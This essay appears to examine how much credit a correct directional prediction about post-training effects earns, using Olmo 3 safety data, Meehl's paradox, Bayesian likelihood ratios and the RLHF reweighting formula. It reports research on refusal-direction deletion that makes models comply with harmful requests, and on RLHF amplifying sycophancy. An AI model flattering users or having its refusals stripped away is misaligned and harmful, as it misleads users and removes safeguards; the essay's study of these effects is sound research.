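# Base rates for predictions about which way post-training moves a language model's behaviour

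## What does post-training do, and what counts as predicting its direction?

Developers train a large language model in two phases. In the first, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The second phase, post-training, is all the training that follows. It makes the model behave like an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. It also changes many measurable properties, including the length of answers, the rate of refusals and how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

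Theories about language models often predict which way one of these measurements will go. If the measurement goes that way, researchers offer the result as evidence for the theory. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the measurement goes that way anyway.

A result from July 2026 shows the difficulty. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) reasoned that because a network's concepts are entangled, training a model to deny its own consciousness might also make it attribute less mind to other things. They gave questionnaires to three small post-trained models, both as released and after an edit that makes them comply with harmful requests by deleting the direction in their internal activations that carries refusals. On a scale from 0 to 10, the released models rated their own minds at 2.17 on average,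 and the edited models at 4.77. The released models rated the minds of non-human animals at 4.04 and the edited models at 5.59, while a sample of 500 people rated them at 6.25. Ratings for chatbots, technology and natural objects followed the same pattern, as did belief in God and the supernatural.

The theory predicted that safety fine-tuning, the part of post-training meant to stop harmful or unwanted responses, would lower a set of ratings, and the ratings were lower. Counting each agreement as a separate success overstates the evidence, because the ratings for "self" and for chatbots were statistically indistinguishable in every condition, so those two agreements are worth little more than one. Quite different theories might also predict that a model that has learned to give guarded answers about its own mind would give guarded answers about a dog's or a river's. Attribution of mind to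 humans showed no significant change, nor did scores on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, although Kim and colleagues had raised the worry in their introduction that this ability would suffer. To judge how strong the evidence is, a reader needs to know what post-training consists of, what exactly Kim and colleagues compared, and how such ratings usually change.

### The stages, in one open model family

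Most companies publish only a finished model, sometimes with its base. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 family, along with the training data, which makes it the easiest place to see what happens between the base model and the finished one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The model is trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the main run, then on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering, and then on long documents. The selected material deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so even this base model has already been trained on some of what post-training teaches.

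The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Olmo 3 has two main branches: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports about 2.3 million Think examples, written by two other reasoning models, and about 2.2 million Instruct examples from a wider range of sources. The Instruct branch starts from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model, because this improved mathematics and code without lengthening the answers (*The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, 2026). The difference between the base model and Instruct after SFT therefore reflects two rounds of fine-tuning.

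The middle stage trains on preferences. In the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains toward responses that the reward model scores highly while staying close to its starting point. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe how direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. The preferences need not come from people. Olmo 3 uses DPO, and for most prompts the "preferred" response is the output of a large model, Qwen 3 32B, while the "rejected" one comes from a version about fifty times smaller. The Instruct branch adds pairs that GPT-4.1 judged.

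The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model produces answers, a program checks them against a known solution or a software test, and training reinforces the answers that pass. Olmo 3 also includes ordinary chat in this stage, with a language model grading the responses. A separate branch, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

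This list has no separate safety stage. Ettinger and colleagues mixed prompts about harmful requests into the other data. These prompts make up roughly 4% of the Think SFT set for the 7B model, 5% of the Instruct SFT set and 10% of the Instruct DPO set. For this family, "the effect of safety fine-tuning" therefore means the effect of a small share of the data in two stages, and no released checkpoint was trained on everything except that share.

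### Metrics, directions and base rates

A metric is a number computed from a model's outputs by a fixed rule, which includes the prompts and the scoring. A directional prediction specifies whether the metric will rise or fall, but not by how much. This is a modest prediction, because a change large enough to see has only two possible directions.

A prediction that accuracy will fall needs to specify the scoring rule, because the choice of rule alone can reverse the result. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked 28 models to forecast quantities in a simulated world, such as a civilization's treasury, that tend to grow and then sometimes collapse. At long range, more capable models did better when their forecasts were scored at a single threshold (rank correlation +0.50), but worse when the same forecasts were scored across the whole range of possible outcomes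 (−0.50).

The base rate of a directional prediction is the share of comparable past cases in which the metric moved in the predicted direction. The set of past cases treated as comparable is the reference class, and choosing it takes judgement. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often twelve Olmo 3 7B checkpoints gave unsafe answers. Both finished main branches were safer than the base model, so the base rate for "post-training lowers unsafe answers" is two out of two. Including the five RL-Zero models lowers it to five out of seven on AILuminate, one of the two benchmarks, because the RL-Zero models trained on mathematics and on general chat gave more unsafe answers than the base. Whether the RL-Zero models belong in the reference class depends on the theory being tested. If the theory is about safety fine-tuning, they don't belong, because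 they never had any.

The effect of post-training also differs between companies. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tests a theory that training text full of markdown leaves a model with a latent tendency to use em dashes, and that RLHF amplifies this tendency. In Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's post-training did the opposite: em dashes fell from 0.49 per thousand words to none, and markdown features from 28 to 5. An OpenAI model in the same study produced 14.03 em dashes per thousand words. The Llama em dash figure is weak evidence because it rests on about four em dashes in ten essays, though the drop in markdown supports it. A reference class drawn from one company's models could give a misleading base rate for another's.

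### Three comparisons that can disagree

"Post-training lowers X" can mean that the finished model has less X than its base model, that one training stage leaves less X than the stage before, or that a new release has less X than the release it replaces. These comparisons require different data, and X can fall in one and rise in another.

The Olmo 3 7B base model gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of the AILuminate prompts. SFT lowered the rate to 4.8% in the Instruct branch and 13.8% in the Think branch, and DPO then raised it in both. On the other benchmark, SORRY-Bench, reinforcement learning lowered the rate again, but neither finished model's rate was as low as the Instruct branch's after SFT. A theory that predicts safer behaviour from post-training is therefore right about the change from base to finished model but wrong about the DPO step. This is possible because the total change is the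 sum of the steps, so a very large early drop can outweigh later increases.

The safety scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for the same family (higher is safer) show how unsteady single steps can be.

| Branch and size | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
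| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

DPO and reinforcement learning each raised the score in three rows and lowered it in one, though not the same one. Three of the eight changes are smaller than one point. On the other benchmarks in the suite, repeated runs of one model typically vary by 0.2 to 1.5 points, so the direction of some of these changes may be due to chance. DPO also made both 7B models slightly safer by this score but less safe by the unsafe-answer rates above, so even a prediction that names the model and the stage can be right on one safety benchmark and wrong on another.

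Comparing a release with its successor involves the most changes at once. Between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, the institute replaced the pretraining data, the base model and the post-training recipe. The safety score of the 7B Instruct model fell from 91.1 to 87.6, while that of the 32B model rose from 84.2 to 89.5. A developer may also design a new release to fix the faults of the old one, so a metric can reverse direction because it had moved too far before.

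Comparing a model with its successor is more informative when the two differ in only one respect. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is the earlier Think 32B with its reinforcement learning continued from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same data. Its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although safety is not among the four domains of that data. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, the score was 69.1 after SFT, 78.6 after DPO, 74.2 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and 69.1 after 2,300. A prediction that reinforcement learning lowers chat quality would be correct here, but the score did not change overall between the end of SFT and the end of training.

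Kim and colleagues made none of these comparisons. Their questionnaires compared a finished model with a copy whose refusal direction had been deleted, and they used the base model only in an analysis of internal geometry. This design has the advantage of keeping the other effects of post-training in both models, but it assumes that the deletion undoes safety fine-tuning and does little else. If the deletion also makes a model more likely to agree with any questionnaire item, ratings would rise for that reason too. However, the ratings for humans barely changed, which counts against this simple explanation. Whether the base models would attribute more mind to animals than the finished models do is a separate question with its own base rate.

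### What a base-against-finished comparison bundles together

The comparison between the base model and the finished model is the most common of the three, because companies often release both even when they release no intermediate checkpoints. Merrill and colleagues describe its two weaknesses in an appendix on the limits of their own design.

One study tested whether post-training makes forecasts worse when a growing series suddenly turns. The base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1, at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, continued simulated epidemics that grow exponentially until an intervention reverses them. At the longest horizon, the instruct model's error was more than ten times the base model's in 41% of the series at the smaller size and 63% at the larger. This never happened on control series with linear growth.

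However, the appendix does not attribute this result to RLHF, because the difference between the base and instruct models also includes the effects of instruction tuning, safety filtering and output-format optimization. According to the appendix, Meta neither separates these components in its published pipeline nor releases the intermediate checkpoints. The column label "RLHF" in the tables is shorthand for all four. A prediction of this result would therefore count as correct whether it came from a theory about preference training or one about instruction tuning.

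What post-training includes also differs from one company to the next, in ways outsiders cannot inspect. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of plainly harmful requests. Such a model hardly belongs in a reference class for safety fine-tuning, whatever its label, so the study's main analysis uses base models that its authors fine-tuned themselves.

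The direct way to isolate the effect of one ingredient of post-training is to train with and without it. Ettinger and colleagues did this on a small scale while choosing their data. Adding safety examples to a trial mix for Think raised the average over a set of general benchmarks from 39.2 to 40.9, while the same kind of addition to a trial mix for Instruct lowered the average from 29.0 to 27.0. The two trials used different mixes and somewhat different benchmarks, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that the direction of an ingredient's effect can vary with the setting.

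### The prompts differ as well

A finished chat model takes its input in a chat template, a set of special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Base models mostly have not learned these markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The study therefore gave the base version plain text and the instruct version the template. The word "philosophy" appeared in under 9% of the base model's answers to questions about introspection and in 34% of the instruct model's. The study notes that some of this gap may come from the difference in prompt format.

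The usual remedy is to show the base model a few solved examples first. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), base models saw two answered trivia questions before the real one, while instruct models saw only the real question, in their chat template. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), examples raised the accuracy of the base Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 percentage points, but at most 22% of its answers came in the numbered steps that the experiment needed. Because the gap between base and instruct models is so sensitive to the prompt, a researcher's choice of prompt can strongly affect how large the "effect of post-training" looks and, in a close case, its sign. The base model can also pick up formatting from the examples, such as lists and bold type. To check for this, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) ran its base models twice, once with the formatting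 marks left in the examples and once without them.

Better designs hold the prompt fixed. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives base and post-trained models the same six worked examples, with no chat template for either. *As a Language Model* (2026) tests models with and without the template to separate the effects of the weights from those of the format.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) provides the fullest check on the effect of prompt format. It compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on how well they predict people's choices in games of several rounds, such as bargaining. With each model in its native format, the base model won 213 of 235 comparisons, nearly ten to one. The ratio fell to 5.0 to one when both models got the same plain text and 5.3 to one when both got the chat template,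 so the direction stayed the same while the margin roughly halved. The check does not cover prompts in free-flowing language, because the base models put so little probability on the permitted answers that Shapira and colleagues could not score them.

Merrill and colleagues also held the prompt fixed. They gave all four Llama models a string of numbers to continue, with no instructions, because base models do not reliably follow a template or return structured answers. In the rest of the study, models are asked for five points of a probability distribution. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the experiment finds an effect of post-training on continued number strings, but does not establish whether the same effect appears when someone asks the model for a forecast.

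## How much credit does one correct directional prediction earn?

A theory can correctly predict which way a measurement moves and still be wrong about why. Psychologists have argued over this problem since the 1960s, because most of their theories also predict a direction without an amount. Little has changed. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* (2022) found at least one directional hypothesis in 72% of the studies in one sample, and no study that specified what size of effect the researchers were looking for.

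### Meehl's paradox

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic statement of the problem in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967). He starts from an ordinary study, in which a theory implies that one group will score higher than another. The researcher measures a sample of each group and runs a significance test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference if the true difference were zero. If that probability is below 5%, the researcher rules out "no difference" and counts the result as support for the theory.

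Meehl's first premise is that the true difference between two groups is almost never exactly zero. Anything a psychologist measures has many causes. The groups would be equal only if every cause had the same average in both, or if the effects cancelled exactly. Meehl thought this held for most experiments too. He was confident that a large enough sample would show a difference in how hungry and well-fed people name colours, because hunger raises arousal.

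Suppose someone picks a theory and an experiment at random and declares that the theory predicts a higher score in the experimental group, although the theory implies nothing of the kind. Nearly every experiment has some true difference between its groups, and the choice of which group to call "experimental" is arbitrary, so the prediction is true half the time. A small or noisy study will miss many of these differences, so the theory will often fail to get a significant result. Larger samples and better instruments make the test easier to pass, because the study misses fewer differences and the irrelevant theory's success rate rises towards one half.

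More precise measurement makes a theory's prediction harder to confirm in physics but easier in psychology. A physical theory usually predicts a number, and a more precise instrument narrows the range of readings that agree with it. Meehl compared a psychologist's correct directional prediction to a weather theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days of April.

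David Lykken, a colleague of Meehl's at Minnesota, applied the argument to a published test of the theory that some psychiatric patients unconsciously believe conception happens through the mouth and birth through the anus. Such patients should be prone to eating disorders. They should also tend to see frogs in inkblots, because frogs have a single opening for waste and reproduction. Of 31 patients who saw frogs, 19 had eating disorders, compared with 5 of 31 who did not see frogs. In *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research* (1968), Lykken reports asking 20 colleagues how probable the theory was, before and after they heard this result. The median answer was 1% both times. The colleagues could easily believe that the association had another explanation. For example, squeamish people might be more likely both to see frogs and to have trouble eating.

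The large size of the effect did not support the theory either, because a large effect supports a theory only to the extent that the theory implies one. Lykken calculated that, on generous assumptions, the theory implied eating disorders in about 33% of the patients who saw frogs. The observed 61% was significantly higher, which suggests that something outside the theory contributed.

### The crud factor

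Meehl called the real associations between almost all the things psychologists measure the "crud factor". In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Meehl (1990) describes an unpublished analysis with Lykken of questionnaires from 57,000 Minnesota high-school seniors. They compared 15 variables, including birth order, religion and liking for school, and found a statistically significant association in all 105 pairs.

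These associations are facts about the students, so a repeat of the survey would find most of them again. Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, separates two kinds of false positive. A statistical false positive is a sampling accident mistaken for a real effect, and the significance level limits how often this happens. It doesn't protect against theoretical false positives, in which a real effect is taken as support for an unrelated theory. Crud is also not always small. Meehl put the typical correlation between the clinical scales of a widely used personality test at .35 to .40, although researchers often use the term to dismiss minute effects, according to *Crud (Re)Defined* (2020).

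Meehl also calculated how often crud would make a worthless theory succeed in a study of ordinary size. With a typical correlation of .30 and 37 people in each group, the study has a 64% chance of detecting the difference. A theory whose predicted direction is chosen at random will therefore get a significant result in its favour 32% of the time, far more often than the 5% that researchers usually have in mind. If the typical correlation is .40, the chance of detection rises to 86% and the theory's success rate to 43%.

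### Is the test really easier to pass?

Leventhal (1994), in *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox*, accepts Meehl's arithmetic but argues that the weakness lies in the directional prediction, not the significance test, so a researcher who switches to another statistical method but still predicts only a direction is no better off. Leventhal accepts only one earlier solution, Lykken's proposal to test several predictions from the same theory. A worthless theory has one chance in two of getting a single direction right, but only one in 32 of getting five right. Lykken warned that predictions from one theory are seldom fully independent, so scoring a set of them takes more care than multiplying their individual chances together.

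In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (January 2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman says that on every earlier reading he missed the article's main point, which is that more data has opposite effects in physics and psychology. Physicists test their own theory, and enough data eventually refutes it, while psychologists test the hypothesis of "no relationship", which hardly anyone believed in the first place. Gelman does not want psychologists to imitate physics, because their strong quantitative models are gross oversimplifications. He recommends building the best model available and replacing it when data reveals its faults.

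A reader objected in the comments that positive and negative effects are often both plausible. If a theory predicts the wrong direction, more data makes the study more likely to show that, so the test does get harder for that theory.

Meehl's own figures support the reader's view. Suppose a true theory implies effects of the same size as the crud, always in the predicted direction. At the lower correlation, a true theory passes 64% of the time and a worthless one 32%. At the higher correlation, the figures are 86% and 43%. A success is twice as likely under the true theory in both cases, so better measurement does not reduce its value. Better measurement does make a failure more damaging, because a failure goes from about half as likely under the true theory as under the worthless one to about a quarter as likely. The paradox remains only in that a psychologist who correctly predicts a sign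 cannot get more than two-to-one support for the theory, while a physicist who correctly predicts a number can get stronger support as instruments improve.

### When the direction is not a coin toss

The ceiling of two to one assumes that a worthless theory has a one-half chance of predicting the right direction, which follows from assigning directions at random. By 1990 Meehl had pointed out that researchers don't choose directions at random. Scores on different ability tests, for example, almost always correlate positively, so anyone who knows the field will predict a positive correlation, whatever theory they hold. Meehl concluded that dividing by two underestimates how often worthless theories succeed, by an unknown amount.

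In post-training, a worthless theory's chance of predicting the right direction can be close to 1 or close to 0, rather than one half, because developers train their models towards particular outcomes and use many of the same methods. If a metric fell in nine of the last ten comparable models, a worthless theory will probably be right about the next one if it predicts a fall and wrong if it predicts a rise. *The power of directional predictions in psychology* (2023) treats the obviousness of a prediction as one factor in how well it tests a theory, along with the obviousness of the theory and the quality of the assumptions that connect the two.

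Tests of language models also lack some of the noise that kept Meehl's worthless theories from succeeding more often. A researcher can test a model on thousands of prompts, so even a modest difference between a base model and its finished version will usually show up. Some differences are still too small to trust, like the changes of under one point in Olmo 3's safety scores. Ten thousand answers from one pair of models also still count as only a single case of post-training.

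### The likelihood ratio

To put a number on the credit, it helps to work with odds, the probability that a theory is true divided by the probability that it is false. A theory with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 0.25, or one to four. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, gives the rule for revising odds in the light of a result, which is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

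The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. Let *p* be the probability the theory assigns to its predicted direction, and *b* the base rate. The ratio is *p*/*b* when the prediction succeeds and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*) when it fails.

The base rate is a reasonable substitute for the probability of the result if the theory is false, because someone who rejects the theory but knows the record of past results would use it to forecast the next one. It is imperfect because the theory, if true, may describe the process that produced that record.

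The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the credit in bits. One bit doubles the odds and minus one bit halves them. Bits are convenient because they add across independent results, whereas ratios have to be multiplied.

The table shows how a correct prediction should change a reader's confidence in a theory at three base rates. It assumes that the predicted result is 95% likely if the theory is true, and that the reader gave the theory a 20% chance before seeing the result.

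| Base rate | Odds multiplied by, after success | Bits | Theory's new probability | Odds multiplied by, after failure | Bits | Theory's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | +0.08 | 21% | 0.5 | −1.0 | 11% |
| 50% | 1.9 | +0.93 | 32% | 0.1 | −3.3 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 9.5 | +3.2 | 70% | 0.056 | −4.2 | 1.4% |

The theory, the confidence of its prediction and the reader's starting view are the same in every row. Only the record of past cases differs. Depending on that record, a correct prediction either leaves the reader's belief in the theory at 21% or raises it to 70%.

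A success can multiply a theory's odds by at most 1/*b*, because *p* cannot exceed 100%. At a base rate of 90% the limit is 1.11, which would raise the reader's confidence in the theory from 20% to just under 22%. At 50% it is 2, the ceiling in Meehl's case, and at 10% it is 10. When the base rate is high, a more confident prediction gains little from a success and loses much more from a failure. If the theory in the top row claimed 99% instead of 95%, a success would multiply its odds by 1.10 instead of 1.06, but a failure would multiply them by 0.1 instead of 0.5.

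A theory loses far more credit by failing a safe prediction than it gains by passing one. In the top row, one failure cancels about thirteen successes. In every row, a failure loses more bits than a success gains. This happens exactly when *b*(1 − *b*) is larger than *p*(1 − *p*), which means that the base rate is closer to 50% than the theory's own figure is. For a theory that claims 95%, this is true of every base rate between 5% and 95%.

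This is fair to the theory because the large loss is also rare. The reader in the top row expects a success 91% of the time. The small gain and the large loss, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out, so the reader's confidence in the theory stays, on average, at the initial 20%.

Meehl complained in 1967 that psychologists reviewing a theory gave its successes and failures equal weight. He argued that this was a logical mistake, because a failed prediction refutes a theory while a successful one is only consistent with it. He qualified this in 1990, pointing out that a prediction never follows from a theory alone. It also depends on assumptions about the measuring instrument, other influences and what the experimenter actually did, and a true theory can still give a failed prediction if any of these is false. In the worked example, the 5% chance of failure under the theory has to cover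 all of these possibilities. If the assumptions are doubtful, *p* should be well below 95%, which shrinks both the reward for a correct prediction and the penalty for a wrong one.

Measurement noise also reduces the credit a correct prediction earns. In *Better Accuracy for Better Science*, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2024) compare an ordinary laboratory with an imaginary one whose faulty software has a 50% chance of swapping the treatment and control results. When the true effect is small (0.15 standard deviations) and each group has 45 people, the two laboratories' estimates look nearly alike.

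A noisy benchmark can reduce the credit that a bold prediction about a language model earns. Suppose a true rise has a 95% probability under a theory and a base rate of 10%, and the benchmark shows the wrong direction 30% of the time. The probability of observing a rise is then 68% under the theory and 34% without it. Observing a rise therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 2, compared with 9.5 if the benchmark had no noise.

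### Predictions that a theory permits but does not require

All of this assumes that the theory specifies a probability, which many theories do not. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) gives the example of a researcher who proposes that stress impairs memory. The researcher can explain worse memory under stress by saying that stress overloads the mind, and better memory by saying that stress sharpens focus. A theory that can explain either result can't be credited with a *p* of 95% for the one that occurred.

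The same question arises for Kim and colleagues' prediction that a model's denial of its own consciousness would spread to its views of other minds. They based this on the entanglement of a network's concepts, but entanglement alone does not determine which concepts move together, or in which direction. A model might equally learn to deny its own consciousness by drawing a sharper contrast between machines and animals, which would also be entanglement but would raise its ratings for animals.

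Suppose the reader splits the 20% evenly between these two versions of the theory. The animal ratings have a 95% chance of falling under one version and a 5% chance under the other, so the chance of a fall under the theory as a whole is 50%. That equals the base rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1. When the ratings fall, the probability of the version that predicted a fall rises from 10% to 19% and that of the other version drops from 10% to 1%, so the probability of the idea they share stays at 20%.

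The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes John Worrall's general account of such cases. Many theories consist of a core claim with some details left open. Evidence used to fill in a detail supports the completed version only if something else supports the core. Worrall's example is the wave theory of light. A researcher can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the spacing of the light and dark bands in a two-slit experiment, but that spacing alone gives no reason to believe that light is a wave. If the calculated wavelength then predicts the result of a different experiment, that success does support the wave theory.

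The counterpart for the entanglement idea would be to work out from one set of ratings which concepts are linked, then use those links to predict how another set will move.

Assigning even odds does not help a theory that leaves the direction open, either. If the theory implied a 50% chance of a fall where the base rate is 90%, observing a fall would multiply its odds by 0.56. The best forecast for such a theory is the base rate itself, which leaves its odds unchanged whichever way the behaviour moves. Researchers rarely publish a probability with their prediction, so readers have to estimate one from the derivation. They can check whether the same premises, with one unstated assumption changed, would have led to the opposite prediction.

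### Results known in advance

A theory may also be offered to explain a shift that researchers in the field already knew about. Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century over how much an already known result can support a theory. William Whewell held that a theory cannot correctly predict something surprising by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, supports the hypothesis.

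The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers knew this long before Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it, and physicists still count it among the strongest evidence for his theory. Yet Bayes' theorem seems at first to rule out any support from known results. Someone who is already certain of a result gives it a probability of 1 with or without the theory, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

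Howson proposes calculating support as if the result were not yet known. Mercury's drift was certain given general relativity and extremely unlikely given the only rival, so it supports general relativity strongly. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, agrees that the question is about what a scientist would have believed, but finds the calculation hard to define. Other beliefs depend on the known result, so removing it would change them too. Belief in the result may have grown so gradually that there was no moment just before scientists learned it. Without the result, scientists might never have thought of the theory.

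The philosopher Daniel Garber proposed a different solution, in which the new evidence is the discovery that the theory implies the result. Howson objects that this credits a logical fact instead of the observations of Mercury. *The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas* (2025) examines Howson's approach.

Whatever its difficulties, Howson's approach gives a usable way to ask what a known record of post-training shifts is worth. Suppose a metric fell in nine of ten models, and a new theory, not built to fit that record, gives each fall 95%. The theory gives the whole record a probability of about 0.32. How much support this provides depends entirely on the rival:

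- If the rival says that each model's direction is a separate coin toss, the record is about 32 times as likely under the theory.
- If the rival says that post-training moves nine models in ten the same way, without saying which way, the record is only 1.6 times as likely under the theory.
- If the rival already has a mechanism that makes nine falls in ten the normal outcome, the ratio is 0.8, and the record slightly favours the rival.

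The easiest alternative explanation to rule out is that each model's direction of change was an independent coin toss. It is also the least plausible, because models trained by similar recipes tend to move in the same direction. Against the more plausible alternatives, ten models moving in the predicted direction are little more evidence than one.

A theory may also have been built to fit the evidence. The LessWrong entry *problem of old evidence* describes a fictional Dr. Bad, who rigs a theory of gravity to produce Mercury's known orbit. One safeguard is to count only predictions made in advance, which Dr. Bad could not have made. The other is to favour simple theories, because equations as short as Einstein's cannot hide a special provision for Mercury. Theories about language models are usually written in ordinary prose, where such provisions are easy to hide, so advance prediction is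 the more practical safeguard.

A claim fitted to data can still be well supported by that data, though. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of a class's average test score, which is calculated from the students' scores and is very well supported by them. Mayo judges the support for a claim by whether the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows what advance prediction adds. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the irregular sequence and guesses that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 outcomes beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's hundredth guess far more, because 99 correct guesses are good evidence of a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. The hundredth guess then seems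 about equally trustworthy from either person, because anyone can see the pattern.

A well-documented post-training shift resembles Lange's alternating coin. Registering a prediction before the experiment shows that the researcher did not adjust the theory to fit the result, but it doesn't change the base rate. If the metric has moved the same way in 90% of past cases, correctly predicting that direction can multiply a theory's odds by at most about 1.11, even if the prediction was registered a year ahead.

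## Why do some metrics move the same way in model after model?

Many of the changes from post-training are side effects. In RLHF, developers reward the responses that people prefer, and any trait that is more common among those responses becomes more common in the trained model. We can state this relationship precisely using the mathematics of the training objective, and use it to forecast a metric's direction by sampling and scoring a model's responses, without a theory of what happens inside the model.

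### The objective and its solution

The RLHF objective trades reward against closeness to the model that this stage of training started from, which is normally the SFT model rather than the base model. Developers measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response, take the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the starting model's probability, then average over the trained model's responses. The result is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. For each prompt, the objective is to maximize

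average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

The number β is the optimization strength. Many papers write a penalty coefficient in place of 1/β, so a small coefficient means strong optimization.

The best possible model under this objective has a simple form. Multiply the starting probability π₀(y) of each response y by the exponential of β times its reward r(y), then divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one:

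π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

We can check this by solving the formula for the reward and substituting it into the objective. For any model π, the objective then equals (log Z)/β minus 1/β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term is the same for every model, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when π is π*. Maximizing the objective is therefore equivalent to matching this reweighted distribution, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states.

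Z cancels when we compare any two responses, so training multiplies the odds between them by exp(β × the difference in their rewards). This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem again, with the starting model as the prior and the reward in place of the evidence.

### Which way a metric moves

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the formula to work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic, that is, more prone to agree with a user's belief even when it is wrong. Their main theorem covers any bounded metric. Let g(y) be the metric's value for a response, let w(y) = exp(β r(y)) be the response's weight, and let E stand for the average over the starting model's responses. The trained model's average of g is then E[g w] / E[w], and E[w] is the constant Z. Subtracting the starting average gives

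shift in g = (E[g w] − E[g] E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(g, w) / Z

The covariance is positive when responses with a high g tend to have a high weight. Z is always positive, so the metric rises if the covariance is positive and falls if it is negative.

When optimization is weak, exp(β r) is close to 1 + β r, and the shift is close to β times the covariance between g and the reward r. For a trait that each response either has or lacks, the direction of the shift then depends on whether responses with the trait earn more reward on average than responses without it.

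Suppose 30% of the starting model's responses have some trait, and each of them earns 0.5 more reward than each response without it. The starting odds of the trait are 3 to 7, or 0.43. At strength 1, training multiplies the odds by exp(0.5), about 1.65, which gives odds of 0.71 and a share of 41%. At strength 4, the multiplier is exp(2), about 7.4, and the share is 76%. The weak-optimization approximation gives 40.5% and 72% for these two cases, both fairly close. At strength 10, it gives 135%, which is impossible, while the exact share is 98.5%.

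The theorem applies to any trait that accompanies reward, even if nobody rewards the trait itself. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a base model whose confident-sounding answers are more often correct. A reward model can learn from this pattern to reward confidence, which training then reinforces.

The same thing can happen with a program that checks only whether the answer is right. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and that 80% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones sound confident, which makes 62% overall. Training then raises accuracy to 90%. The checker gives all correct answers the same reward and all wrong answers the same reward, so the shares that sound confident stay at 80% and 50%. The overall share rises to 77% because more of the answers are correct.

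A reward model's score depends on many features of a text, so its covariance with any metric that varies will almost never be exactly zero. Nearly every such metric should therefore move at least a little during RLHF, whether or not anyone has a theory about it, much like Meehl's crud factor. The direction depends on what the starting model tends to write and which responses earn reward. It tends to recur because developers train on similar text and reward similar qualities. The baseline for a theory that predicts a rise in some trait is therefore a forecast made by scoring a few hundred responses with a reward model and comparing the average scores of those with and without the trait.

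### When the direction reverses, and when nothing moves

Comparing average rewards can fail under strong optimization, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a constructed example. Suppose every response that agrees with the user earns 1, while most corrections earn 0 but one in twenty earns 3. Agreement earns more on average (1 against 0.15), so weak optimization increases it. As β grows, the few corrections that earn 3 come to outweigh everything else. The table compares this case with the earlier one, starting from a 30% share in both.

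| Optimization strength | Trait always earns 0.5 more | Trait earns 1; other responses usually earn 0, rarely 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 37% |
| 2 | 54% | 13% |
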